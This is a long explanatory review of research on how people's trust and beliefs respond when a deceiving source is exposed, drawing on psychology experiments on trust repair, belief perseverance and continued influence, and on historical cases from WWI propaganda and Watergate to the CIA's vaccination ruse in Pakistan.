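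Denial is a poor strategy for a source whose deception has been proved. The candidate in the hiring experiment had only been accused, so her denial might have been true. If an inquiry has published emails in which a newspaper editor ordered fabrications, readers can tell that the editor's denial is false too. The apology in the hiring experiment also included a promise not to repeat the offence. Schweitzer and colleagues separated the two and found that the promise helped but the apology did not, so some of the benefit that Kim and colleagues attributed to apology may have come from the promise.

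### Believing that people can change

Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Wood (2010), in *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, tested whether people's beliefs about moral character affect their willingness to trust again. Volunteers read an essay arguing either that character can improve or that it is fixed, then played a similar $6 trust game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *I'm sorry, I've changed, I promise*, their partner, which was actually a computer, kept the money in the early rounds. The volunteers then received an apology and a promise of better behaviour. Those who had read that people can change were much more likely to trust the partner again.

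An earlier working paper, *Beyond Belief* (2008), by Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Kray, suggests that people who think character is fixed are not always less forgiving. Its participants negotiated and learned only afterwards that the other side had deceived them. Those whom the researchers had led to believe that negotiating ability is fixed kept trusting the deceiver, while those taught to see it as changeable trusted the deceiver less.

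Both results make sense if people who believe in fixed traits hold on to their first impressions. In the trust game, the partner cheated from the start, so the first impression was bad. In the negotiation, the first impression was good and the evidence of deception came later. The negotiation is more like the exposure of a long-trusted newspaper, and it suggests that some readers may lower their trust too little because they have already decided what kind of paper it is. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, however, because one concerned beliefs about moral character and the other concerned beliefs about negotiating skill.

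### When the researchers are the deceivers

Participants in the Schweitzer experiment also had reason to distrust the researchers, who had invented their partner. Psychologists often deceive participants and tell them afterwards. Economists generally forbid deception because they fear that people deceived in one experiment will not believe the instructions in the next. Barrera and Simpson (2012), in *Much Ado About Deception*, note that the disagreement is mainly about these practical consequences rather than ethics. It has led researchers to test directly what people do after learning that a whole profession sometimes lies to them.

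In *To deceive or not to deceive*, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) told 129 participants at a Berkeley laboratory that they were playing a trust game with another person when their partner was a computer. Another 132 played with real people. The researchers revealed the deception at the end of the session. Two to three weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to take part in new experiments.

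Of the participants who had been deceived, 51 per cent came back, compared with 58 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deception reduced the return rate among women from 66 to 43 per cent, while the rate among men was higher after deception, at 65 per cent compared with 48. Only the result for women remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

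Those who returned behaved much as before towards other people. When the researchers gave them $20 to divide with a stranger, deceived participants kept an average of $14.92 and the others kept $14.58. In a prisoner's dilemma, 68 per cent of deceived participants and 65 per cent of the others chose not to cooperate. The deceived participants made more contradictory choices between lotteries, 14 per cent compared with 3, perhaps because they no longer took the experiment seriously. In the full sample, that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Jamison and colleagues showed their results to psychologists and economists, each group thought the data supported what it already believed.

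Almost half of the participants never returned, so the study can't separate changes in people's behaviour from changes in who took part. *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* (Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser, 2022) describes a replication that lost only 8 per cent of its participants between sessions and found no difference in behaviour.

Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) compared participants from psychology, economics and online pools. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive*, an article with the same title as Jamison's, reports that they recruited more than 600 people and deceived none of them. Past experience of deception did not make people more suspicious. When asked directly, members of psychology pools expressed more suspicion than members of economics pools, but online participants expressed the least, although researchers are usually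 free to deceive them. Suspicious participants made much the same decisions as trusting ones, and the data favoured suspicion having no effect, rather than some effect, by more than 30 to 1.

Rahwan and colleagues ran two experiments with over 2,000 online workers, who could earn more by misreporting coin flips or dice rolls. In the second, only 11 per cent said that no researcher had ever deceived them. Workers with experience of deception were more suspicious and paid closer attention to what the researchers told them, but they cheated no more than others. Among those who had never been deceived, 31 per cent expected that being deceived would reduce their trust in researchers.

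These findings are hard to reconcile with the lasting damage in the trust game unless the purpose of the lie matters. The partner in the game lied to take participants' money, whereas researchers lie to get an unbiased measurement, usually with little harm to participants, and explain the deception afterwards. In the second study by Rahwan and colleagues, 78 per cent of participants thought that researchers should be allowed to misstate the purpose of a study. *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research* found that false instructions and false feedback did not reduce trust in psychological researchers, but unprofessional conduct by the experimenter did.

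Regular participants may also seem calm about deception because people who resented it stopped taking part, as many of the women in the Berkeley study apparently did. Experiments that follow everyone from the first deception avoid this problem, but they are rare and cover weeks rather than years.

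## Do people drop what a discredited source taught them?

People can stop trusting a source and still believe what it told them, as some readers of the *Harbour Gazette* may have done with the ferry story. Psychologists have studied this in three largely separate lines of research. In belief perseverance, people keep an impression after learning that the evidence for it was invented. In the sleeper effect, people at first discount a message, for example because they distrust its source, but it influences them more later. In the continued influence effect, a false claim still affects people's reasoning after a correction.

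### Impressions that survive a debriefing

The debriefing at the end of a deceptive experiment lets researchers test whether a false belief outlasts its basis. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. They told each performer that she had succeeded or failed at an unfamiliar task, then explained that they had fixed the result at random beforehand. In the second experiment, observers watched both the task and the debriefing. Performers and observers still judged the performers' ability partly by the false results. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how such impressions persist, generally corrected the performers' views of themselves.

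People may keep believing what a discredited source told them partly because they have explained it to themselves, and the explanation doesn't depend on the original evidence. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave participants two case studies suggesting that people who take risks make either better or worse firefighters. They asked some participants to explain the connection in writing, then revealed that the cases were fictitious. Participants still leaned towards the theory they had read, and the results suggested that explaining it was part of the cause. Similarly, if a *Gazette* reader has worked out that repairs are expensive and inspections rare, an inquiry into the newspaper can't refute those reasons for suspecting the ferry company.

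Recent debriefings have worked much better. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), researchers led 52 per cent of participants to believe in an event that had not happened. Immediately after the debriefing, 6.8 per cent still believed in it, and three days later 8 per cent of those who replied did. *Debriefing works* (2023) followed people for a week after a detailed debriefing about fake news stories. Most of those who still remembered the events in the stories no longer believed they had happened. In both studies the researchers confessed promptly and had no reason to keep up the deception. That is seldom true of a source that has deceived the public for years, so the results probably show how well a retraction can work under good conditions rather than how well it usually does.

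### Does a rejected message gain influence later?

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students articles on four current controversies and varied the source named at the end of each. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, for example, named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Among the students, 94 per cent considered Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1 per cent considered *Pravda* trustworthy. The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

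The students learned about as many facts from the distrusted sources as from the trusted ones, but the trusted sources changed their opinions more. Immediately after reading, a net 23.0 per cent had moved towards a trusted source's position, compared with 6.6 per cent for a distrusted one. Four weeks later, agreement with the distrusted sources had risen on all four topics. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) puts the increases at between 0.13 and 0.32 standard deviations. With so few students, none of them is distinguishable from chance.

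Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 datasets from experiments of this kind. On average, people who had been given a reason to discount a message agreed with it 0.08 standard deviations more at the later test, but so did people who had never read the message. The change was clearer among people who had read it from a credible source, whose agreement fell by about 0.2 standard deviations. The gap in influence between trusted and distrusted messages therefore narrowed mainly because the trusted ones lost influence.

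A true increase appeared under narrower conditions. If people learned the reason for doubt after reading the message, and had the motivation or knowledge to think about it carefully, their agreement later rose by about 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to roughly the 60th percentile. Agreement did not rise when the reason for doubt came first.

A newspaper scandal meets both conditions for readers who cared about the stories, because the deception is always exposed after they have read them. However, most of the increase came from experiments in which a note declared the message false (0.22). When the only reason for doubt was an unreliable source, the average was 0.02. It was 0.09 if people learned about the source after the message, but even that could be due to chance.

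How much people agreed with the message immediately after reading it matters more for residual belief. Although their doubts reduced its effect, those with a reason to discount the message already agreed with it 0.19 standard deviations more than people who had not read it.

### Discrediting the source and correcting the claim

In a typical experiment on continued influence, participants read a news report in which, say, a waterworks shuts down because of dead fish and someone blames a chemical company. The report later withdraws the accusation. Many participants still treat the company as guilty when they answer questions such as whether it should take responsibility. Most of these studies correct the claim without discrediting its source.

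*Don't believe them!* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) compared correcting a false claim with discrediting its source. In the first experiment, 292 Americans read five invented news articles. In most of them, someone made a false claim, such as a researcher who recommended a blood-pressure drug for menopause. Some versions then corrected the claim, while others revealed that the source had a conflict of interest, such as undisclosed funding from the drug's manufacturer. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants answered questions that measured how much they relied on the claim, on a scale from 0 to 10.

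| What participants read | Average reliance on the claim | Share of the claim's effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 4.11 | – |
| False claim, unchallenged | 6.87 | 100% |
| False claim, source discredited | 5.17 | 38% |
| False claim, corrected | 4.62 | 18% |
| False claim, corrected and source discredited | 4.17 | 2% |

The last column is the reliance above the no-claim level divided by the 2.76 points that the unchallenged claim added. Discrediting the source removed most of the claim's effect, correcting the claim removed more, and doing both left no detectable effect. Discrediting alone might have removed less if the articles had not also told readers to disregard the original information.

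A second experiment, with 564 people, included media outlets as sources and added a second kind of discrediting, a history of false and misleading claims. When a media outlet had such a history, 42 per cent of the claim's effect remained, compared with 30 per cent for an individual. The media outlet case is the closest of these tests to the exposure of a newspaper like the *Gazette*. Ecker and colleagues suggest that people expect news outlets to get some things wrong and so forgive them more easily.

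The same participants rated how much they would trust the source and believe its new claims. For a media outlet with a bad record, trust fell by 2.0 points on a ten-point scale, belief in new claims by 1.3 and reliance on the old claim by 1.4. People discounted old and new claims about equally, and trust fell more than either, as in the earlier Bayesian calculation.

The newest experiment gives a less encouraging result. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) had 435 people read the waterworks story. The accusation came from either a professional journalist, presented with an example of accurate reporting, or a blogger, presented with an example of misleading reporting. Half of the participants learned about the source just before reading the accusation, and the others only after reading it and answering questions about what had happened. Everyone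 later read a retraction and, after 45 minutes of other tasks, rated statements that assumed the company was guilty.

When participants learned beforehand whether the source was reliable, those with the reliable source later relied on the accusation about 0.7 standard deviations more than those with the unreliable one. When participants learned this afterwards, the difference was about 0.06 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. People who did not yet know the source accepted the accusation as readily as those who knew it was reliable, and did not revise their view when they learned it was unreliable.

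Differences in design could explain why information about the source that came after the claim worked for Ecker and colleagues but not for Hey and colleagues. In Ecker and colleagues' articles, the attack on the source's honesty came immediately after the claim and was usually on the same subject. Hey and colleagues described one earlier lapse by a blogger, on a separate screen, after participants had already interpreted the events. They also tested participants much later. A scandal that breaks years after publication is closer in timing to Hey and colleagues' experiment, but proof of systematic fabrication is far more damning than one misleading post. Neither experiment tested strong evidence that arrives late, as it usually does in real exposures.

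### Forgetting, gaps in the story and reasonable doubt

Psychologists have three main explanations for why people still believe some of what a discredited source told them. People may forget the source, or forget that the claim came from it, sooner than they forget the claim. A correction may leave events unexplained, so people keep the false explanation because they have no other. Or they may reason, sensibly, that a dishonest source could still have been right this time.

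Forgetting accounts for some of the sleeper effect. In the 11 data sets where Kumkale and Albarracín could make the comparison, agreement rose more when fewer people remembered the reason for doubt. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, agreement with a distrusted speaker rose by 0.11 standard deviations over time, but fell by 0.21 if the researchers reminded participants who had spoken. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

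But forgetting can't explain why people in Ecker's experiments relied on a discredited claim a few minutes after reading it. Warnings also don't always wear off. In *Debriefing works*, people found debunked stories less believable a week later than stories they had never seen. People tend to believe statements more once they are familiar, but *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) found the reverse for statements that researchers had marked as false. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021), however, found that warnings about fake news helped only briefly. How long a warning lasts may depend on how thoroughly people take it in.

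Hey and colleagues designed their experiment to test the idea of a gap. They asked participants what they thought had happened, once after the accusation and again after the retraction. The more a participant's second account still blamed the company, the more that person relied on the accusation 45 minutes later, with a correlation of 0.57. Some correlation is expected because both sets of questions concerned the same events. The effect of timing is better evidence. If residual belief arose only when people tried to recall the claim and its source, information about the source should have helped whenever it arrived before the test. Hey and colleagues concede that participants who learned it late may not have recalled it.

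Earlier experiments also support this explanation, since false claims persist more when they explain why an event happened. The evidence is weaker for opinions about people. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports three experiments in which participants read about a man called John. The researchers later retracted one claim about him, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. Other details were consistent with the claim, such as a visit to a marriage therapist. Even so, the evidence that the claim still influenced opinions of John after the retraction was mixed.

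Reasonable doubt explains much of what happened in Ecker's first experiment. A conflict of interest doesn't prove a claim false, so some of the 38 per cent that survived discrediting may have been warranted. Participants who had both a correction and a reason to distrust the source had little basis for believing the claim, and they gave it up. Connor Desai and Reimers, whom Ecker and colleagues cite, found that a correction worked equally well whether it attributed the falsehood to deception or to an accident. This fits the same account, because once people accept that a claim is false, the motive behind it is irrelevant to whether they should believe it.

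Other results are harder to defend as reasonable. Participants in the waterworks experiment did not use information about a source when it arrived late, though someone weighing the evidence properly would have. A motive to lie about the subject of a claim should also discredit the claim more than a general record of inaccuracy does. Ecker and colleagues expected this but found no difference for media outlets and a small difference in the opposite direction for individuals, though their descriptions of a bad record may simply have sounded worse than their descriptions of a motive to lie.

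### What reduces residual belief?

The largest measured improvement came from telling people which claims were false as well as discrediting the source. In Ecker's first experiment, this left 2 per cent of a claim's effect instead of 38 per cent. An inquiry that publishes a list of a newspaper's fabricated stories should therefore correct readers' beliefs more than one that establishes only that the newspaper lied.

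Offering another explanation of the events, such as a disease that killed the fish, also helps. Hey and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that this weakens the false claim's continued influence but often does not eliminate it. If a scandal was invented, there may be no real event to explain. Researchers have suggested that revealing why the source lied could then serve as the explanation, but in Ecker's second experiment, telling people about a source's motive worked no better than telling them about its bad record.

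Corrections should repeat the false claim. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) found that explicitly reminding readers of the original claim in a correction significantly reduced the claim's influence and helped readers remember the correction. Some psychologists had feared that repetition would make the claim more familiar and therefore more believable.

Warnings work best before people meet the claim. In the waterworks experiment, learning that a source was unreliable made a difference of 0.7 standard deviations when people learned it beforehand, and almost none when they learned it afterwards. In 2010, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang found that even advance warnings that explicitly described continued influence only reduced it and did not eliminate it. When a long deception comes to light, a warning is too late for everything people learned from the source while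 they trusted it.

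## What followed the exposure of government propaganda?

Some governments have deceived whole populations for years, and pollsters were sometimes surveying the public when the truth came out. But wars, recessions and elections changed opinion at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the exposure. Of the four cases here, only East Germany in 1989 gave researchers a good comparison group.

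### Atrocity stories and the Holocaust

When the German army invaded Belgium and France in August 1914, its soldiers killed thousands of civilians, often because they wrongly believed that civilians were shooting at them. The historians John Horne and Alan Kramer, in *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001), count about 6,400 deliberate killings, 674 of them in the Belgian town of Dinant.

British propagandists mixed these facts with rumour. In May 1915 a government committee under Lord Bryce, a former ambassador to Washington, published a report based on some 1,200 statements, mostly by Belgian refugees. The statements were unsworn, and the committee had not questioned the witnesses itself. The report's account of mass shootings was largely right, but it also included unverified stories of soldiers mutilating women and bayoneting babies. Lord Northcliffe's newspapers, including *The Times* and the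 *Daily Mail*, also exploited the real killings. The Conversation's *Press baron and propagandist who led charge into World War I* describes how they treated some 5,000 reported civilian deaths as evidence that Germans in general were barbarians.

In April 1917 the same newspapers reported that Germany was boiling down its own dead soldiers for fat. Part of their evidence was a genuine German article about a plant that processed *Kadaver*, a word that normally means animal carcasses. In 1925 the American press reported that John Charteris, a former head of British army intelligence, had boasted of inventing the story, which he denied. The historian Joachim Neander points out that the British government did not publicly admit the story had no foundation until seven years after the fighting ended. Arthur Ponsonby, a politician who had opposed the war, collected this and many other false stories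 in *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928).

By the 1930s, according to Horne and Kramer, many people in Britain and the United States thought the atrocities in Belgium had been largely invented. This was an overcorrection. The corpse factory story was a good reason to doubt other stories that rested only on the word of British propagandists, but there was other evidence for the killings at Dinant, since German soldiers had described such shootings in their own diaries.

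Neander and Randal Marlin argued in a 2010 article on the Northcliffe press that the corpse factory story also encouraged people to disbelieve early reports of the Holocaust. The clearest evidence concerns officials. In August 1943, William Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, did not find reports of German atrocities credible. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Great Britain & the Holocaust* gives his disbelief as one reason Churchill did not know the scale of the killing. In a note that month, Cavendish-Bentinck wrote that the reports of gas chambers reminded him of the corpse factory, a lie that had led people to dismiss true stories as propaganda. He recognized this danger but made the same mistake. A few days later, the British government persuaded the United States to remove mention of the gas chambers from a joint declaration on German crimes in Poland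 because it considered the evidence insufficient.

People drew different conclusions from the same memory. Neander quotes another man who wondered whether a new horror story was true and thought it "a good deal more likely" to be true than such stories in the last war.

The evidence about the wider public is weaker. In early 1943 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether the reported killing of two million Jews was true or "just a rumor". According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Policy During WWII*, 47 per cent thought it was true, 29 per cent thought it was a rumour and 24 per cent had no opinion, although Allied leaders had publicly confirmed the figure. But Gallup didn't ask why people doubted the report, and the killing of a whole people would have been hard to believe even if the British had never lied. To isolate the effect of the earlier propaganda, researchers would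 at least need to compare people who remembered it with people who had never heard of it.

By late 1944, three in four Americans had come to believe that the Germans were committing mass murder, George Gallup (1944) reported in a newspaper column. The wording of the question had changed, but so had the evidence, because Western journalists had by then visited the Majdanek camp in Poland, which Soviet troops captured that July. If distrust from the First World War was holding belief back, evidence that did not depend on the British or American governments overcame much of that distrust.

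Belief in the scale of the crime lagged much further behind. In November 1944, when the Germans and their collaborators had murdered well over five million Jews, just under a quarter of respondents believed that more than one million people had been murdered in concentration camps (Greene and Newport, 2018, *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust*). Another 36 per cent put the number at 100,000 or fewer.

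Disbelief also cannot explain most of the American reluctance to help. In November 1938, two weeks after the Kristallnacht attacks on German Jews, 94 per cent of Americans disapproved of the Nazis' treatment of Jews, but 72 per cent opposed admitting more Jewish exiles. Greene and Newport attribute the reluctance to unemployment, prejudice and a wish to stay out of European affairs. The earlier propaganda may have contributed to that wish. In 1941 about four in ten Americans still thought entering the First World War had been a mistake, a view they could hold without doubting any particular report about the Nazis.

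### East Germany in 1989

During the summer and autumn of 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West through Hungary and Czechoslovakia. State media ignored the crisis at first, then blamed it on Western plots. In September the ruling party's newspaper, *Neues Deutschland*, printed a railway cook's claim that people-smugglers had drugged him with a menthol cigarette and taken him to the West. East Germans could detect the deception while it was still going on by comparing such stories with what they knew about colleagues and relatives who had left. Most could also watch West German television, which showed the refugees crossing the border.

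A minority of the population, mainly around Dresden and in the far north-east, lived too far from the western transmitters to receive the broadcasts. Gläßel and Paula (2019), in *Sometimes Less Is More*, used this difference to measure the effect of the exposure. They combined 17,551 approval ratings of state media, taken from East German state television's weekly viewer surveys, with daily data on the content of West German news. If exposed censorship angers people, approval should fall when Western news contradicts the official version, mainly in places where people can see the contradiction. They found this pattern, and people who had access to the Western reports strongly disapproved of the censored news.

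This is much better evidence of cause than a national trend, because the refugee crisis, the shortages and the protests affected people with and without Western reception. None of these alone would explain why disapproval depended on reception. The main risk is that the surveys were unreliable. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) warns that East German audience research used questionable and manipulative methods. But if those methods inflated approval by about the same amount in every area and week, the comparison would remove the error.

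The effect of discovering a lie is hard to separate from the other effects of watching Western news. Viewers may have turned against state television because Western reporters criticised the regime persuasively, or because pictures of people leaving made them want to leave too. The evidence that discovering the lie changed their view would be stronger if viewers rated state television's news lower but not its sports coverage.

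Earlier research on the same difference in reception concludes that Western television increased East Germans' support for the regime on balance, because its entertainment made life under communism more bearable. Viewers had also known for years that the official news was selective. Among East Germans interviewed in West Germany after emigrating in early 1984, 85 per cent had watched Western news at home and only 14 per cent had watched the main state bulletin, *Aktuelle Kamera*, according to bpb. Emigrants were unusually hostile to the regime, but the figures suggest that many people had stopped relying on official news long before 1989. Obvious falsehoods about an event in their own lives still made viewers angrier.

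Gläßel and Paula studied approval of the news over a period of weeks, so their results are little help in judging how long the distrust lasted or how it compares with the lasting effects of surveillance by the Stasi, the secret police.

### Vietnam and Watergate

In August 1964 President Johnson's administration told Congress that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American ships twice in the Gulf of Tonkin. The second attack almost certainly never happened. Officials later claimed progress in Vietnam that they privately doubted. The public learned of those doubts in June 1971, when *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the war. A year later, burglars working for President Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. Nixon denied any part in covering up the break-in until his own tape recordings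 proved otherwise, and he resigned in August 1974.

*Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) compiles surveys that track the decline in Americans' trust. In 1964, 77 per cent trusted the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". By December 1974, only 36 per cent did.

| Between surveys | Main events | All (points) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
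| 1964–66 | Escalation in Vietnam | −12 | −9 | −19 |
| 1966–68 | Tet offensive, urban riots | −3 | −5 | +6 |
| 1968–70 | Nixon replaces Johnson, invasion of Cambodia | −8 | −14 | +1 |
| 1970–72 | Pentagon Papers | −1 | −4 | +1 |
| 1972–74 | Watergate revelations, oil crisis, recession | −17 | −12 | −24 |

More than half of the fall in trust came before the Pentagon Papers were published in 1971, and trust hardly changed between the surveys before and after publication. Americans may still have cared about the Papers, but many readers already believed that the government had misled them, so the documents gave them little reason to change their minds. Journalists had written about Johnson's "credibility gap" since 1965, and television coverage of the Tet offensive in 1968 had shown that the war was going worse than officials claimed. The deceptions revealed in the Papers were also mostly by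 earlier administrations.

Some of the early decline probably had little to do with deception. The war was costly and divisive even for people who believed what officials told them, and it coincided with riots and bitter conflict over civil rights. Because the surveys were two years apart, they can't reliably show how much each of these causes contributed to the 23-point drop by 1970.

The evidence that exposure mattered is better for Watergate. Trust fell by 17 points in about two years, and twice as much among Republicans as among Democrats, although Republicans still held the presidency. The gap between the parties shrank from 14 points in 1972 to 2 in 1974. Inflation and the oil crisis affected supporters of both parties. If they lowered trust equally in each, something else caused the extra 12-point drop among Republicans, and Watergate is the obvious candidate. But this comparison can't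 measure Watergate's total effect, because Democrats heard the revelations too. Republicans also had further to fall, and some of the anger in December 1974 was about President Ford's pardon of Nixon three months earlier.

Trust later partly recovered. Polls by CBS News and *The New York Times* put it at 49 per cent in November 1986, 18 per cent in February 1995 and 31 per cent in January 2001. By October 2001, six weeks after the terrorist attacks of 11 September, it was 55 per cent, although the government had not shown in those nine months that it was more honest. The pollsters asked whether the government does "what is right", and people's answers also reflect national unity, the economy and who is president.

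By September 2025 trust had fallen to 17 per cent. Polls in 2026 used different questions but also showed low trust. Jones (2026) reported in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* that trust in all three branches of government was at a record low. According to International Business Times' *Trust In the Executive Branch Hits Lowest Level Ever* (2026), 33 per cent trusted the executive branch, compared with 40 per cent in 1974.

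Much of the recent movement in these figures depends on which party holds the White House, so they don't show that Americans are still reacting to Watergate. AP-NORC (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 per cent, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41. That question comes closer than the older one to asking whether people believe what the government tells them. The same evidence about the agencies' honesty can't explain such large swings in opposite directions unless the two parties interpret it very differently. A commentary in Government Executive, *Let's play a drinking game* (2026), adds that trust has also declined in other institutions and other countries, which a purely American scandal would not easily explain.

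### Iraq's missing weapons

Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the American and British governments told their publics that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Search teams found no stockpiles. In the autumn of 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

Whether this was systematic deception is still disputed. Official American inquiries mainly blamed bad intelligence analysis. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented its claims with more certainty than the evidence justified. On that account, ministers may have believed the weapons existed while misleading the public about how strong the evidence was.

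Most of the fall in American trust after 2001 came too early for the missing weapons to have caused it. In the CBS and *New York Times* polls compiled by Bell, trust dropped from 55 per cent in October 2001 to 38 per cent in July 2002, eight months before the invasion. It was 36 per cent in July 2003 and 40 per cent a year later, even after David Kay, the former chief weapons inspector, had told the Senate that "we were almost all wrong". The next low figure, 29 per cent, came in September 2005, days after the government's failures during Hurricane Katrina.

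Trust differed between the parties. Among Republicans, it was 51 per cent in July 2003 and 50 per cent in October 2006, so the news about the weapons apparently made no lasting difference to them. Their trust then fell to 31 per cent in 2007. Among Democrats, trust was already down to 25 per cent in July 2003 and fell to 20 per cent by October 2006. In a Harris poll in July 2006, half of Americans still said that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction when the war began, up from 36 per cent in early 2005.

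Trust in the government's handling of foreign affairs is more relevant to the Iraq war than trust in government generally. Americans' trust in their government to handle international problems fell from 83 per cent just after the 2001 attacks to 51 per cent in 2007, according to Gallup (2010). By then more than 3,000 American soldiers had died in Iraq, and those deaths might have lowered trust even if Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction.

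In Ipsos MORI surveys, the share of British people who trusted politicians to tell the truth stayed at about a fifth from 2002 to 2008. It fell to 13 per cent in 2009, after newspapers revealed how members of Parliament had abused their expenses. But the surveys asked about politicians in general. British people may have become much less willing to believe Tony Blair, the prime minister who took them to war, without changing their already low opinion of other politicians.

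The press had repeated many of the false claims. *The New York Times* admitted in May 2004 that some of its coverage had not been rigorous enough. That September, Gallup found that trust in the mass media had dropped from 54 to 44 per cent in a year. But Gallup conducted the poll during a separate scandal, after CBS News had broadcast documents about President Bush's military service that it could not authenticate. Either the repeated false claims or the CBS scandal could have caused the drop, and trust was back to 50 per cent a year later.

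The intelligence agencies tried to repair their reputation by being more open about uncertainty. From 2007, published American intelligence estimates explained what the analysts meant by high, moderate or low confidence. The agencies' credibility was tested when a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus on 21 August 2013. The British Joint Intelligence Committee judged that the Syrian government was very probably responsible. On 29 August the prime minister, David Cameron, told the House of Commons that Iraq had poisoned "the well of public opinion". The House rejected his motion in favour of military action by 285 votes to 272.

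A CNN poll in early September 2013 found that about eight in ten Americans believed the Syrian government had gassed its own people, yet most did not want Congress to authorise an attack. *Fewer Americans Than Ever Trust Gov't to Handle Problems* (Wilke and Newport, 2013) reported that, at almost the same time, trust in the government's handling of international problems was 49 per cent, then the lowest on record. Americans could distrust the government's judgement about a war and still accept its factual case for one. Many British legislators likewise argued about what an attack would achieve and whether it was legal, as well as about who had used the gas. Iraq had given people good reason to doubt promises of a short and successful war, whatever they believed about the weapons.

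In late 2021 the United States began warning that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Some skeptics explicitly cited Iraq. At a State Department briefing in February 2022, the Associated Press reporter Matt Lee demanded evidence for an allegation about Russian plans and said he remembered the claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. François Heisbourg, an adviser to French officials, later told *The Washington Post* that people in France considered American intelligence prone to political manipulation.

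But other doubters had reasons unrelated to Iraq. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said after Russia invaded Ukraine that French analysts had thought Russia's losses in conquering the country would be too great. They accepted that Russian troops were at the border but misjudged what Putin would do with them. The British government, whose intelligence on Iraq had been as wrong as the Americans', shared the American view and repeated the warnings in public.

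### How each public treated the next true warning

On the evening of 9 November 1989, the East German party spokesman Günter Schabowski announced that citizens could travel abroad freely and that, as far as he knew, the rule applied immediately. After years of false news, East Berliners had little reason to rely on this. Buhl (2012) recounts that they went to the Wall after West German television had interpreted the new rules, and that they were still sceptical when they set out. Within hours, the crowds had tested the announcement by walking through the border crossings.

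Americans in 1943 could not test reports from occupied Poland in this way, and independent witnesses did not reach the camps until more than a year later. Americans had a similar problem after Watergate. When President Carter warned in 1979 that the energy shortage was real, many suspected that the oil companies had contrived it. Drivers could see the queues at petrol stations but could not tell whether the companies were holding back supplies. Their suspicion may have had more to do with the oil industry than with Watergate.

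People also seem to have been more suspicious of claims that resembled the earlier lie. Cavendish-Bentinck compared the gas chambers with the corpse factory because both stories involved Germans and the industrial treatment of bodies. Syria, like Iraq, was a Middle Eastern dictatorship accused of using forbidden weapons, and the accusation again came with a proposal to attack. It is reasonable to suspect a claim because it shares a subject with an earlier lie if the same people are making it from the same kind of evidence. But by August 1943, the reports about gas chambers came largely from Polish and Jewish sources, who had no part in inventing the corpse factory.

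In both 1938 and 2013, most Americans condemned a foreign government's crimes or believed they had happened, but still rejected the proposed response. Votes and refugee policies are therefore poor measures of whether a public believed a warning. The 1944 poll on the number of deaths revealed doubts that a question about whether the murders were happening would have missed. The warnings about Ukraine were unusual because the United States published a specific prediction that events would soon confirm or refute. After the invasion, Burkhard publicly acknowledged that the Americans had been right, and within weeks the head of French military intelligence lost his post.

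## What followed the exposure of deception in medicine and public health?

In Pakistan, the CIA used a vaccination campaign as cover for spying. In Tuskegee, Alabama, American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The evidence on government propaganda came mostly from opinion polls, but for these two deceptions researchers also have records of what people did after the exposure, such as whether they vaccinated their children or saw a doctor. In both cases the news mattered more to some groups than to others, so researchers can compare those groups, which they can't do for most national scandals.

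### The vaccination ruse in Pakistan

In July 2011, two months after American forces killed Osama bin Laden, *The Guardian* revealed that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan to hunt for him. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimated how the news affected vaccination. The CIA had suspected that bin Laden was hiding in a compound in Abbottabad, and it wanted DNA from the children in the compound to compare with his late sister's. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers to give hepatitis B vaccinations in the city without telling the workers the purpose. It is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA.

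According to a summary the two economists wrote for the Cato Institute, the news helped the Pakistani Taliban, a militant movement that had campaigned against vaccination since the early 2000s. Its preachers had called the polio vaccine a plot to sterilise Muslims. After the exposure they intensified the campaign, and a religious edict of June 2012 cited Afridi as proof that polio workers could be spies.

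Most Pakistani children who receive the polio vaccine get their first dose within three months of birth. Parents of children born after July 2011 therefore decided whether to vaccinate after the news broke, while parents of children born before March 2011 had mostly decided already. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used a difference-in-differences design, with birth dates in place of survey dates, to compare the change in vaccination between these two groups of children across districts. They expected a larger fall where Islamist parties had done well in the 2008 election, because parents there were more likely to hear the Taliban's messages and believe them.

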